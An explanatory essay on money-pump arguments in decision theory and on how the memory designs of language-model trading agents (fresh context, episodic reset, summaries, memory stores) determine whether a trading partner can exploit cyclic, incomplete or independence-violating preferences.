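# How memory design affects whether AI agents can be exploited through a sequence of trades

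## What an agent carries from one decision to the next

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent that makes it, that leaves the agent worse off than if it had refused them all. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue about which patterns of preference are rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) credits the argument to Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1955. Money pumps now matter in practice because AI agents buy, negotiate and invest for people. In such an agent, a large language model (a program trained to continue text) chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that if a model's choices run in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), a trading partner can exploit them to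 extract wealth from whoever the agent works for.

To prefer one thing to another means, roughly, to take it when both are on offer. A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so for a model "prefers A to B" has to mean something like "takes A more than half the time". Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C always prefers A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of preferences that are not transitive. Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, each by enough to pay a dollar for the swap. He starts with computer C and 100 dollars. He pays a dollar to get B, another to get A, and a third to get C back, which leaves him with the computer he started with and 97 dollars.

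A person might notice at this point and stop. Whether an AI agent can notice depends on what its designers let it remember.

### One offer, four designs

Suppose a language-model agent takes Alex's place. On Monday it starts with computer C and 100 dollars and trades once around the loop. On Tuesday it goes around again and ends with computer C and 94 dollars. The partner then repeats Monday's first offer.

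In a fresh-context design, each decision is a new call to the model, and the model reads only fixed instructions and the current offer:

> You trade computers for a client. Reply ACCEPT or REFUSE. You hold a type C computer. Offer: give the type C computer and 1 dollar, receive a type B computer.

This is letter for letter what the model read on Monday morning.

An agent with episodic reset keeps the full history within one episode and deletes it before the next. If an episode is a day, the software adds Tuesday's trades to the same instructions and offer:

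> Today, trade 1: gave type C and 1 dollar, received type B. Trade 2: gave type B and 1 dollar, received type A. Trade 3: gave type A and 1 dollar, received type C.

An agent that keeps no memory between tasks can find a loop of trades within its current task but has no record of a loop from an earlier one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as the usual way to build, deploy and evaluate language-model agents, and calls the result "stateless between tasks by construction".

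A summary design (developers also call it compaction) replaces the earlier history with a shorter text, which a model usually writes. If the agent's two days form one long conversation, the added text might be:

> Summary: several computer upgrades so far with a reliable partner, 1 dollar each. Current holding: type C. Next step: consider further upgrades.

The summarizer could have described the same six trades as "paid 6 dollars, back where we started". The model that makes the next decision has only the version the summarizer wrote.

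Finally, the agent may have a memory store: saved entries that outlast an episode and that the software retrieves into later decisions. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for the company's Claude models, the model first requests a list of file names and sizes, then opens the files it wants, and the application returns their contents with numbered lines. In that format the agent might read:

> Here's the content of /memories/partner.txt with line numbers: 1 Partner charges 1 dollar per swap. 2 Monday: three swaps, ended with the computer we began with.

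If the model opens some other file, these two lines have no influence on the decision, even though they sit on the disk.

Real products mix the designs. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Compaction*, the software summarized a conversation by default only once the input passed 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If each trade took 50 tokens, a plausible figure, an agent could make 3,000 trades with the full history in view before the first summary. According to the company's newer *Compaction overview*, developers can also choose when to summarize, and can keep the latest turns word for word while summarizing only the older ones.

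### Why nothing else carries over

A model computes each reply from the input text and its weights, the numbers set during training. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so a call leaves the model unchanged. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "memory-less functions" for this. But *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that "stateless" refers only to the weights, and that a deployed product can hold plenty of information in the current prompt and in external logs, profiles and documents. That information affects a decision only when something puts it back into the input. According to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), AI coding assistants rebuild their whole context at every call, including old results that nobody will refer to again.

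The commercial interfaces work the same way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with each request. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, which changes who keeps the text and not whether the model has to read it. (OpenAI bills for all the earlier input again even when the developer sends only a pointer to it.)

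A developer can write the model's "earlier" replies by hand, as Anthropic notes, so the history in the prompt may contain trades that never happened. The reasoning a model produces before answering is also text, which OpenAI returns in encrypted form for the developer to send back. If the software drops it, the next prompt may include the agent's acceptance of a trade but not its reasons.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can hold something in mind that appears nowhere in the text. They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model settles on a number and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" across the ten questions should add up to one. For 11 of the 17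 models the total was below 0.05, because they almost always said "no". A few totals were near one, but this is weak evidence that those models had chosen a number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 mostly by saying "yes" to seven, and its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact scores are out of date. The explanation is that a choice the model doesn't write down isn't stored between calls, and this applies to any model that carries over only text.

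Some agents carry information from the past that no one can find by reading the prompt. *LiveMem* (2026) adds a recurrent module, a fixed-size block of numbers that the system updates as it reads and keeps after the original text has left the context. This exception does not apply to products of the kind described above, but anyone who inspects an agent's memory should first check that it has no such module.

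### The agent as a rule

All this allows a compact description. Call everything about the past that reaches the model at a given decision the agent's *record*. The agent is then a rule that turns fixed instructions *I*, a record *r* and an offer *o* into a probability:

P(accept | *I*, *r*, *o*)

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, gives nearly the same rule. It separates all stored memories from those the software retrieves for the current step. Only the retrieved memories belong to the record.

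| Design | Record when an offer arrives | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Empty | Nothing |
| Episodic reset | All offers and replies so far in this episode | Tuesday's three trades |
| Summary | A summary of older history, plus any recent turns left word for word | "Several upgrades", 1 dollar each |
| Memory store | Retrieved entries, plus whatever the current episode keeps | Two lines about Monday, perhaps with Tuesday's trades |

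An "empty" record can still contain information about the past. The offer includes the fact that the agent holds computer C, which reflects earlier events, though this information is the same as it was on Monday morning. A partner can also include a claim about the past in an offer ("you agreed to this yesterday"), which adds the partner's version of events to the record, whether or not it is true.

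### The record and the account

The agent's *account* is what it owns and owes: the computer, the dollars, and any promises it has made to deliver or pay. The account exists in banks, ledgers and warehouses, and every accepted trade changes it, even if the trade doesn't appear in the record. Ding and colleagues make a related distinction between an agent's internal memory records and its external commitments, such as a half-completed purchase.

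So forgetting a loss does not undo it. In the illustration, the fresh-context agent reads the same prompt before its first trade and before its hundredth. By then it has gone through 33 rounds of the loop, made 99 trades and has one dollar left. None of its prompts showed any sign of these losses, though its trading partner may have kept a complete record.

Designers can easily copy part of the account into the record. They could add a line such as "balance: 94 dollars", but a model that doesn't know the agent began with 100 dollars couldn't tell from this that the agent had lost money. The line "Started with type C and 100 dollars; now type C and 94 dollars" would expose the pump without any trading history. Strictly speaking, the agent would then no longer have a fresh context in the sense used here, since the model would receive a fact about the past.

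### Gambles and plans

Alex's case involves no chance, but many arguments about exploitation do, and they need three more terms.

A *lottery* is a gamble with known prizes and known probabilities, such as a ticket that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. Under the *independence axiom*, an agent's preference between two gambles should not change when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. An agent that prefers a sure 40 dollars to the coin-toss ticket should therefore also prefer a 50% chance of 40 dollars to a 25% chance of 100, because each new gamble gives a 50% chance of getting the original option and a 50% chance of getting nothing. The axiom is easily confused with the "independence of irrelevant alternatives" that Buchanan and Foster test, which requires that adding a third option to a menu not change the relative odds of choosing between the first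 two.

*Dynamic consistency* means carrying out the plan that was judged best earlier, as long as nothing unforeseen has happened. An agent that plans in January to save in June is consistent if it then does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a familiar failure, in which a person always intends to save for retirement but prefers to spend as each chance to save approaches.

A fresh-context agent has no record of the plans it made earlier, so it cannot act on them. At best, it reaches the same judgement again. It is harder to say whether breaking a plan shows irrationality. That depends partly on separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.

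### Fixed inconsistency, noise and history effects

An agent may make a series of foolish-looking trades for any of three different reasons, only one of which involves memory.

A *fixed inconsistency* is a pattern in the rule itself. Even when the record is held constant or empty, the model's answers to different offers are inconsistent with one another in the same way at every call. Alex's circle is an example. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such circles by asking five models which of two moral violations was worse. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output distribution, so random sampling did not affect the results. Each model faced 12 sets of comparisons, which gave 60 cases. In 36 of them a single ranking agreed with the model's majority choice on every pair, and in the other 24 no ranking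 did. Listing the same two options in reverse order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Pooling each model's answers hid most of this, and four of the five models then appeared to have a transitive ranking.

These were moral judgements, made without any reasoning before the answer, and models can be more consistent about money. When Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between investments described by expected return and risk, transitivity was at or near its perfect score. The circular preference over computers in the illustration is therefore an assumption about the agent, not a typical finding. Presentation did affect the models in their tests. Moving an option to another place in the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it, though this changed the actual choice only when the options were nearly equal in value. A partner who controls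 the layout might still be able to exploit this. If an agent leans towards whichever of two near-equal goods is listed first, the partner can list B first to sell B, then list C first to sell C back, and charge a small fee each time. This is an inference from the result, since their experiment did not include a sequence of trades.

*Sampling noise* is variation between answers to an identical prompt, and it arises because the software selects the model's output partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. For a one-token answer with only two permitted replies, the formula that Buchanan and Foster use reduces to

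P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*τ*))

where *d* is the model's internal score for accepting minus its score for refusing, and *τ* is the temperature. With *d* = 1 the agent accepts 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5, and the figure approaches 100% as the temperature falls to zero. When a model reasons before it answers, chance enters at every token of the reasoning as well.

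An agent can lose money through random errors even if it has no memory of past trades, because the errors need not average out when its trading partner chooses the offers. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of refusing a pointless swap that would lose it one dollar. If the partner can make the offer 100 times at no cost, the agent loses 20 dollars on average, with no favourable trades to offset the loss.

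A *history effect* occurs when changing an agent's record changes its probability of accepting the same offer under the same instructions. In the rule's notation, P(accept | *I*, *r*, *o*) differs from P(accept | *I*, *r′*, *o*), where *r* and *r′* are two different records. For example, an agent might refuse to trade away computer A because its log shows how much it paid for it, or accept a seventh swap because it accepted the previous six. A fresh-context agent cannot show a history effect because its record is always empty. If its instructions stay the same, it is equally likely to accept the same offer on Monday and on Tuesday.

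Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models in Korean on everyday decisions faced by students. They measured noise by comparing repeated runs of the same problem, and something close to a history effect by putting a model's previous answer back into its context and counting how often the decision flipped. The flip rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.85 across models. In the newer group of models it averaged 0.385, and it fell to 0.069 when the prompt made the model sort its information into facts, assumptions and evaluative signals before deciding. Any single flip could be noise, since some decisions would have changed on a second run anyway. But Lee and Park found almost no variation when they held the carried-over state fixed, which suggests that the main source of variation was how the models built that state. The study is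 a preprint about student dilemmas, and it measures the consistency of the decisions, not their quality.

Memory can also change the effect of a random mistake. With a fresh context for each decision, accidentally accepting a trade costs the agent a dollar but doesn't affect its next decision. Under the other designs, the acceptance may go into the record, where the agent can mistake it for a deliberate choice and keep accepting trades. But the record can also help the agent stop. If it shows that the agent has spent three dollars and still has the same computer, the agent has a reason to refuse the fourth swap that it wouldn't have with a fresh context.

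## Checking whether cyclic or incomplete preferences can be exploited

A record of three wasted dollars doesn't help an agent whose decision rule ignores it. How the agent must use the record depends on what is wrong with its preferences. The literature on money pumps deals mostly with cyclic preferences, which run in a circle, and incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options neither ranked nor counted as equal. A record can protect the agent in both cases, but an agent with cyclic preferences has to refuse trades it wants, while an agent with incomplete preferences only has to be careful about trades where it has no preference.

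### Preferences that run in a circle

For example, suppose an agent has Alex's preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) and starts with A. In a fresh context it pays 1 dollar for every swap, so after 300 trades it holds A again and has paid 300 dollars.

Now suppose the agent records its past holdings and balances, and follows an extra rule never to return to an earlier holding with less money than it had then. It swaps A for C and C for B, then refuses to buy back A. It loses 2 dollars instead of 300, but it now holds B, which it ranks below the A it started with. It would have done better to refuse every offer, so this is still a short money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses a narrower definition, on which the victim must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, and must know in advance what offers it faces. This case is not a money pump on that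 definition.

The rule has another drawback. At the third offer, the agent would rather have A than B, even at the price, but the rule makes it refuse. Stopping at a different point wouldn't help. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* points out that no choice will satisfy a person with circular preferences, because there is always another option he prefers. Levy considers exploitability a sign of this defect rather than the defect itself, so a record can limit the losses without removing the defect.

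If the software wipes the record, the agent starts losing money again. It now treats B as its starting point, pays another 2 dollars to buy A and then C, and refuses to buy back B. With 300 offers and a wipe after every thirtieth, it loses 20 dollars in total.

### Preferences with gaps

Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and might still prefer neither if a dollar were added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, just as it would decide between two pots that each hold ten dollars. A language model with incomplete preferences might accept a swap about half the time, whether the swap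 is free or costs a dollar.

A *souring* of an option is a slightly worse version of it, such as A−1, which is item A with one dollar less. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−1 but has a gap between B and each of them. The agent starts with A, and the partner offers B for A, then A−1 for B. The agent's preferences don't rule out either swap, and if it makes both, it has paid a dollar to get A back. Gustafsson calls this pump "non-forcing" because the preferences don't require the agent to go along with it. He considers it a poor scheme for the partner, who may only end up trading B for A.

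The partner's chances improve if it can repeat its offers cheaply. As an illustration, suppose it makes 40 offers. Whenever the agent holds A, the partner offers B at no charge, and whenever the agent holds B, the partner offers A for a dollar. The agent has no record and accepts each offer with probability one half, independently of the others. If *N* is the number of offers it accepts, it pays on every second acceptance, so the number of sourings is *N*/2, rounded down. On average this is

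E[⌊*N*/2⌋] = E[*N*]/2 − P(*N* is odd)/2 = 10 − 0.25 = 9.75

so the partner gains about 24 cents per offer.

Thornley's proposed policy prevents this by forbidding the agent to choose any option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Giving up an item in a trade counts as turning it down, so an agent that has swapped A for B will refuse A−1. It has no sourings over the 40 offers.

The policy can't work without a record. When the partner offers A−1 for B, an agent that used to hold A has to refuse, but an agent that started with B is free to accept. In a fresh context, both read the same prompt, so both accept with the same probability. A developer could instruct a fresh-context agent always to refuse this trade, but that would fill the gap with a preference for B over A−1, and the developer would have to do the same for every other gap a partner might find.

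### Why the policy costs the agent so little

According to Thornley, the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can predict its later choices and take them into account. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the policy forces it to take C because B is worse than A. Since C is worse than B, by transitivity C is also worse than A. Turning down A could therefore only lead to something worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

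Real trading agents seldom know what offers are coming, but they don't need to if they can always refuse an offer and keep what they have. Suppose that what an agent holds now is no worse than anything it has turned down. If the partner offers something strictly better, transitivity ensures that the new item is also no worse than anything turned down, so the policy allows the swap. If the offer is not strictly better, the agent can refuse it without acting against a preference. In both cases, the agent still holds something no worse than anything it has turned down, so the same reasoning applies to the next offer. The argument fails if the holding can lose value by itself, as fresh fruit or a share can.

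The policy also fails for circular preferences. An agent that has swapped A for C would have to refuse B, because B is worse than A. Keeping C would then also break the policy, because C is worse than B, which the agent has just refused.

### How much a wipe can cost

Suppose that in the 40-offer illustration the software wipes the agent's record after every tenth offer. The three wipes then divide the offers into four stretches of ten. An agent that follows Thornley's policy can suffer at most one souring per wipe, so at most three in total.

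The agent pays only when it buys A. To pay twice in one stretch, it would have to buy A, give it up for B, and buy it again for another dollar. The policy forbids the second purchase because the record still includes the better A that the agent gave up. So no stretch can contain more than one souring. The first stretch contains none, because the agent started with an A that had cost it nothing, and any A it could buy back is worse. There is therefore at most one souring per wipe.

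The partner in the illustration can't take three dollars from the agent. Once the agent makes a swap in either direction, the policy blocks the return swap until the next memory wipe. The agent therefore makes at most four swaps, and only the second and fourth cost it a dollar each. It will almost always lose exactly two dollars, because the chance of it refusing ten permitted offers in a row is less than one in a thousand.

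The bound holds only if the agent follows the policy without error, its preferences stay the same, and its record shows everything it has turned down since the last wipe, including what it held when the stretch began. The bound also assumes that the partner charges only for A. If the partner charged a dollar in both directions, the agent could pay once in each of the four stretches, including the first. The bound limits the number of sourings but not their size. If the agent's gap is so wide that it still has no preference between the options after a 50-dollar fee, the partner can charge 50 dollars at a time.

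### Petersen's formal version

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns the policy into a formal rule and proves how far it protects an agent. The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which comes from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Under Strong Maximality, an agent eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another, then any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as one already eliminated. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, lets the agent follow any currently acceptable plan that was not strictly worse than another currently acceptable plan at an earlier point.

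The proofs require only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, so the preferences needn't be transitive. When there is no uncertainty, nobody can force an agent with such preferences into a sure loss, even if it considers each choice in isolation and uses plain Strong Maximality. A fresh-context agent could follow this rule too, since it depends only on the options currently available. The agent's preferences therefore allow the 9.75 sourings in the illustration but don't force them.

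The agent needs the dynamic rule to avoid those losses as well. Petersen proves that the rule is enough for *naive* choosers if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Naive choosers plan ahead but don't consider whether they will later depart from the plan. The rule works without this condition for *sophisticated* choosers, which predict their own later choices and plan around them. *Resolute* choosers avoid such losses because they always keep to their earlier plan.

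The AI researcher John Wentworth objects in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent with this rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that an agent might choose B from a menu of A, B and a slightly improved A, then choose the improved A when it sees the same menu again, which an agent that preferred B wouldn't do.

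Their disagreement matters to anyone who tests an agent whose record gets wiped. Before a wipe, the agent may refuse every time to swap B for A−1, and a tester would conclude that it prefers B. After the wipe, it may accept the same swap, which would make the earlier refusals a history effect, though a useful one.

### Does a lost option matter?

Gustafsson objects to the idea behind such policies. He argues that when the agent chooses between B and A−1, it can no longer have A, so its earlier chance to keep A gives it no reason to favor either option. This argument relies on separability. In his view, the mistake was giving up A. The only options after that are B and A−1, so giving up A could lead to A−1, which is worse, and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to A. A cautious agent that knows what is coming therefore keeps A, and it needs no record to do so.

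But Gustafsson then shows that this sort of caution leads the agent into another trap, the Precaution Money Pump. The agent starts with A and knows that it will face these choices:

1. Pay 1 dollar to keep A and end the dealing, or go on.
2. Pay 2 dollars to keep A and end the dealing, or go on.
3. Swap A for B and end the dealing, or go on.
4. Choose between A and B−1.

The agent works backwards. At step 4 it might choose either option. At step 3 it therefore takes B, since going on might leave it with B−1 and can't lead to anything it prefers to B. So at step 2 it is in effect choosing between A−2 and B, and it might choose either. At step 1 it therefore takes A−1, since going on might leave it with A−2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to A−1, and so it pays a dollar to keep an item it already had.

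Thornley's policy also keeps the agent out of this trap. If the agent turned down B at step 3, it can't choose B−1 at step 4, so it keeps A. If it turned down A−1 at step 1, it can't choose A−2 at step 2. Refusing to pay at step 1 therefore leaves it with A or B, so it has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, the Conservative Approach, under which an agent follows the plan it adopted unless it prefers not to. He accepts that if rationality required this, his argument for complete preferences would fail. But he sees nothing irrational in choosing B−1 at step 4, because the agent's only reason for planning to avoid it was that B was better, and B is no longer available.

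Gustafsson may be right, but an agent can follow the policy even if rationality doesn't require it. Thornley claims only that agents with gaps have good reason to follow it, since it protects them from pumps without making them act against their preferences. Gustafsson also notes that Wlodek Rabinowicz, who proposed the Conservative Approach, emphasized that it is rational to *expect* to follow it later. That expectation is enough for the agent to avoid paying at step 1, because it would pay there only out of fear of what it might do at steps 2 and 4.

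The sunk-cost objection is also weaker when an agent doesn't know what offers are coming. In Gustafsson's examples the agent knows every future offer, so it learns nothing new from its past trades, but a real trading agent can. If a partner has twice sold the agent's own item back to it for a fee, that is evidence of what the partner will do next, and even an agent that ignores sunk costs should take it into account.

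### Pumps that work against foresight

An agent with circular preferences can avoid the ordinary money pump by looking ahead. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a version with a single fee. The agent starts with A, and the partner offers C for A, then B for C, then A−1 (A minus the fee) for B. If the agent refuses an offer, the trading ends. An agent that knows this can use *backward induction*, which means predicting its last choice first and working back to the present. It would accept the third offer because it prefers A−1 to B. The second offer is therefore a choice between A−1 and C, and it would keep C. So the agent accepts the first offer, refuses the second and ends up with C without paying anything.

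A persistent partner can get around this by making three offers in total and repeating any that the agent refuses. The agent will accept the last offer, whatever it is. If it has already taken C, accepting B leads to A−1, while refusing only delays B until the last offer. It prefers A−1 to B, so it accepts. At the first offer, accepting also leads to A−1 and refusing leads to B, so it accepts for the same reason. The agent therefore makes all three trades and pays, even though it foresaw the whole sequence.

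This reasoning assumes that after making an irrational choice, the agent would still choose rationally and expect itself to. Many philosophers doubt that it should. The doubt matters in practice for a language model, because sampling noise can lead it to make irrational choices. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem with their Upfront Money Pump, which ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer. The partner first offers to let the agent pay a dollar to keep A. If the agent refuses, the partner offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The agent would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A. It would therefore accept the second offer, because it prefers B to C. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between A−1 and B, and it pays the dollar because it prefers A−1.

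The argument that paying is rational for an agent with these preferences is by contradiction. If refusing the first offer were rational, the agent would still trust its own judgement at the second offer and would take B. But it prefers A−1 to B, and it could have had A−1 by paying at the first offer, so refusing that offer was not rational.

The same method can extract a much larger sum. If the agent will always pay one more cent to move up its circle of preferences, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can extend the sequence backwards until the first offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02, which the agent accepts. At one cent per offer, the full sequence contains about a hundred million offers, but the partner only has to make the first.

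The table applies the three pumps to different agents with the same circular preferences.

| Agent | Ordinary pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the current offer | Pays 1 dollar, holds A | Pays 1 dollar, holds A | Pays nothing, holds C |
| Foresees every offer and its own choices | Pays nothing, holds C | Pays 1 dollar, holds A | Pays 1 dollar, holds A |
| Sticks to a plan to refuse everything | Keeps A | Keeps A | Keeps A |

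The Upfront pump doesn't work on an agent that considers only the current offer, because paying a dollar to keep what it already has looks like a bad deal. It does work on the agent with foresight, and a record of past trades can't prevent this because the agent loses money at the first offer, before it has made any trades. However, the agent can safely refuse the first offer if it plans to refuse every offer and can rely on that plan still being in its record at the third. It has no such assurance if the software will delete the plan before then.

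### Gustafsson's case against sticking to a plan

The agent in the last row of the table, which keeps A every time, is resolute. Gustafsson argues that this way of avoiding exploitation stops looking plausible once its defenders explain how it works.

The agent might follow its plan even though it prefers not to, as with the rule that stopped the circular agent after it had lost 2 dollars. Gustafsson considers following a plan this way irrational, because the agent's preferences at the moment of choice should already reflect everything it cares about. Adopting a plan could instead change the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants to trade A for C. This defeats the pump but supports the argument behind it, since the agent had to give up its circular preferences to be safe.

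Adopting the plan might instead make the agent unable to depart from it, as the ropes kept Odysseus from going to the Sirens. Gustafsson replies that binding oneself to a plan is an additional option, which the original problem didn't include. Even if it were available, it might be too expensive to be worth choosing.

Finally, the agent might care about keeping to its plan, or about not being money-pumped. Its choice would then be between B and "A−1 when I could have kept A", rather than simply between B and A−1. *Money-Pump Arguments* raises two objections. First, if we could describe outcomes as finely as we liked, we could make any series of choices look rational. Second, Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about an opportunity that has already gone.

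These arguments are about what makes preferences rational. Gustafsson says explicitly that he is defending money-pump arguments, not claiming that money pumps are effective schemes, and he isn't worried that people in experiments don't let anyone pump them continuously. A developer has different concerns. Software outside the model can block every trade that would return the agent to an earlier holding with less money, restraining it as the ropes restrained Odysseus. This may change the philosopher's problem, but that doesn't matter to a client who wants to keep their money. The software needs a list of earlier holdings. If it gets the list from the account ledger, it can protect even a fresh-context agent, but if it relies on the agent's own record, the list covers only holdings since the last wipe.

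## Checking whether arguments for the independence axiom apply

An agent can lose money to a trading partner even if its preferences contain no cycles and no gaps. Suppose an agent prefers a sure 3,000 dollars to an 80% chance of 4,000, because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. In the second choice, it will probably get nothing with either gamble, so it tries for the bigger prize. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this pattern in experiments on people, published in 1979. Gustafsson gives an example with larger sums, in which someone prefers a sure million to a one-in-two chance of three million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of three million to a two-in-three chance of one million.

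These preferences violate the independence axiom. We can add a draw before each of the first two options, so that the agent has a 25% chance of receiving the option and otherwise gets nothing. The sure 3,000 then becomes a 25% chance of 3,000, and the 80% chance of 4,000 becomes a 20% chance of 4,000. Under the axiom, the agent's preference should stay the same after this change, but here it reverses.

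### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Suppose the agent holds the 25% ticket and will pay 50 dollars for each trade it prefers. Before the draw, the partner offers the 20% ticket for the agent's ticket plus 50 dollars, and the agent accepts. The draw eliminates the agent three times out of four, leaving it 50 dollars poorer. If the agent is still in play, its ticket now gives it an 80% chance of 4,000 dollars. The partner offers to replace this with a sure 3,000 dollars for another 50 dollars, and the agent accepts again. It ends up with 100 dollars less than if it had refused both offers. The agent is certain to lose at least 50 dollars, and its average loss is 50 + 0.25 × 50 = 62.50 dollars.

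All of the partner's average profit comes from the second swap. The 20% ticket is worth 800 dollars on average and the 25% ticket 750, so in the first swap the fee the partner collects only makes up for the difference. In the second swap, the partner hands over 3,000 dollars and receives the fee and a ticket worth 3,200 on average, a gain of 250. This swap is available a quarter of the time, so the partner's average profit is 62.50 dollars. That profit depends on whether the agent accepts the second offer, which depends on the agent's memory.

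### What each kind of chooser needs

A naive chooser accepts every trade in the scheme. Before the draw, it compares the available plans and prefers to buy the 20% ticket and keep it. After the draw, it compares the remaining plans and prefers the sure 3,000. It needs only a description of what it can still get, without a record of the past or a forecast of its later choices.

A sophisticated chooser predicts that if it buys the 20% ticket, it will later swap back and end up with its old ticket, having paid one or two fees. It therefore refuses the first offer and loses nothing. To do this, it must predict the later offers and its own replies. A fresh-context agent can do so without knowing anything about the past if its prompt describes the offers, since it can work out how it would reply to the second one.

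But foresight exposes the agent to a different scheme, which Gustafsson calls the Independence Money Pump. The agent starts with the 20% ticket. The partner announces that if the agent survives the draw, it may exchange its 80% chance of 4,000 for a sure 3,000 at no charge. The partner also offers to withdraw this exchange now for 50 dollars. The sophisticated agent knows that it would take the free exchange, so if it doesn't pay, it in effect holds a 25% chance of 3,000. It likes that less than the 20% ticket minus 50 dollars, so it pays. It could have kept the same ticket for nothing by refusing both offers, and it is 50 dollars worse off than if it had, however the draw turns out.

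A resolute chooser refuses both offers, because that was its plan. In the earlier scheme, it pays 50 dollars once, for the 20% ticket, and then keeps the ticket. This isn't a money pump, because the agent gets something it wanted at that price. To follow its plan, the agent needs the plan in its record. If the plan appears only in the model's reasoning and the software drops that reasoning, the plan is lost, like the unwritten numbers in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

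| Chooser | What it needs | Starts with the 25% ticket, pays for each swap | Starts with the 20% ticket, can pay to end the dealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing beyond its present options | Pays 50, and another 50 if still in play | Pays nothing, ends up with a 25% chance of 3,000 |
| Sophisticated | A forecast of the offers and its replies | Pays nothing, keeps the 25% ticket | Pays 50, keeps the 20% ticket |
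| Resolute | Its earlier plan | Pays 50 once, keeps the 20% ticket | Pays nothing, keeps the 20% ticket |

An agent that satisfies the axiom needs none of this. For instance, an agent that cares only about average winnings prefers the 80% chance of 4,000 to the sure 3,000, and the 20% ticket to the 25% ticket. Its preferences are the same before and after the draw, so it makes no difference whether it remembers.

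### Which violations the pump catches

Gustafsson's pump works directly only on an agent whose preference reverses. Some agents break the axiom in a milder way. Suppose an agent prefers 2,950 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but is indifferent between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. A 25% chance of 2,950 is worse than a 25% chance of 3,000, so if the agent's preferences are transitive, it must prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 2,950. Its preference therefore fully reverses when 2,950 replaces 3,000, and the pump applies.

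This step fails if the agent has a preferential gap between the two tickets rather than being indifferent. The agent may still lack a preference after the prize is lowered by 50 dollars, so the partner may never find a reversal to exploit. Gustafsson rules out this case with his separate argument that rational preferences are complete. Anyone who rejects that argument, as Thornley does, can accept the money pump against reversals and still deny that it supports the full axiom.

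In a test of a language model, a trading partner can therefore count on the first swap only if the model favours the 20% ticket by some margin and still favours it when it costs 50 dollars. A near-even split between the two tickets could reflect indifference, a gap in the model's preferences or sampling noise.

### Why a fresh context obeys separability

Both schemes rely on separability, which Gustafsson assumes here. After the draw, the agent can no longer reach the outcome in which it was knocked out or return to its earlier choice, so he thinks it should ignore both.

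A fresh-context agent that reads only about its present options has no way to do otherwise. Its second prompt might be:

> You hold a ticket with an 80% chance of paying $4,000. You are offered $3,000 in exchange for the ticket and $50. Reply ACCEPT or REFUSE.

The model's input would be the same if the client had bought this ticket five minutes ago and there had never been a draw, so the model must accept with the same probability in both cases. In this sense the agent satisfies separability by construction.

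If an agent ignores its earlier plan because the software leaves that plan out of the prompt, its behavior is no evidence that a rational agent would ignore the plan. Similarly, a doctor who never sees medical records will prescribe the same drug to any two patients with the same symptoms, but this doesn't show that the records are irrelevant to what she should prescribe.

A developer can also get around the restriction without storing anything. The fixed instructions could describe the whole problem, including both tickets, the draw and all the offers, and tell the model to work out the best plan from the start and follow it. On the second call, the model rereads the description, again works out that the best plan was to buy the 20% ticket and keep it, and refuses to swap. It acts like a resolute chooser without a record of having chosen a plan.

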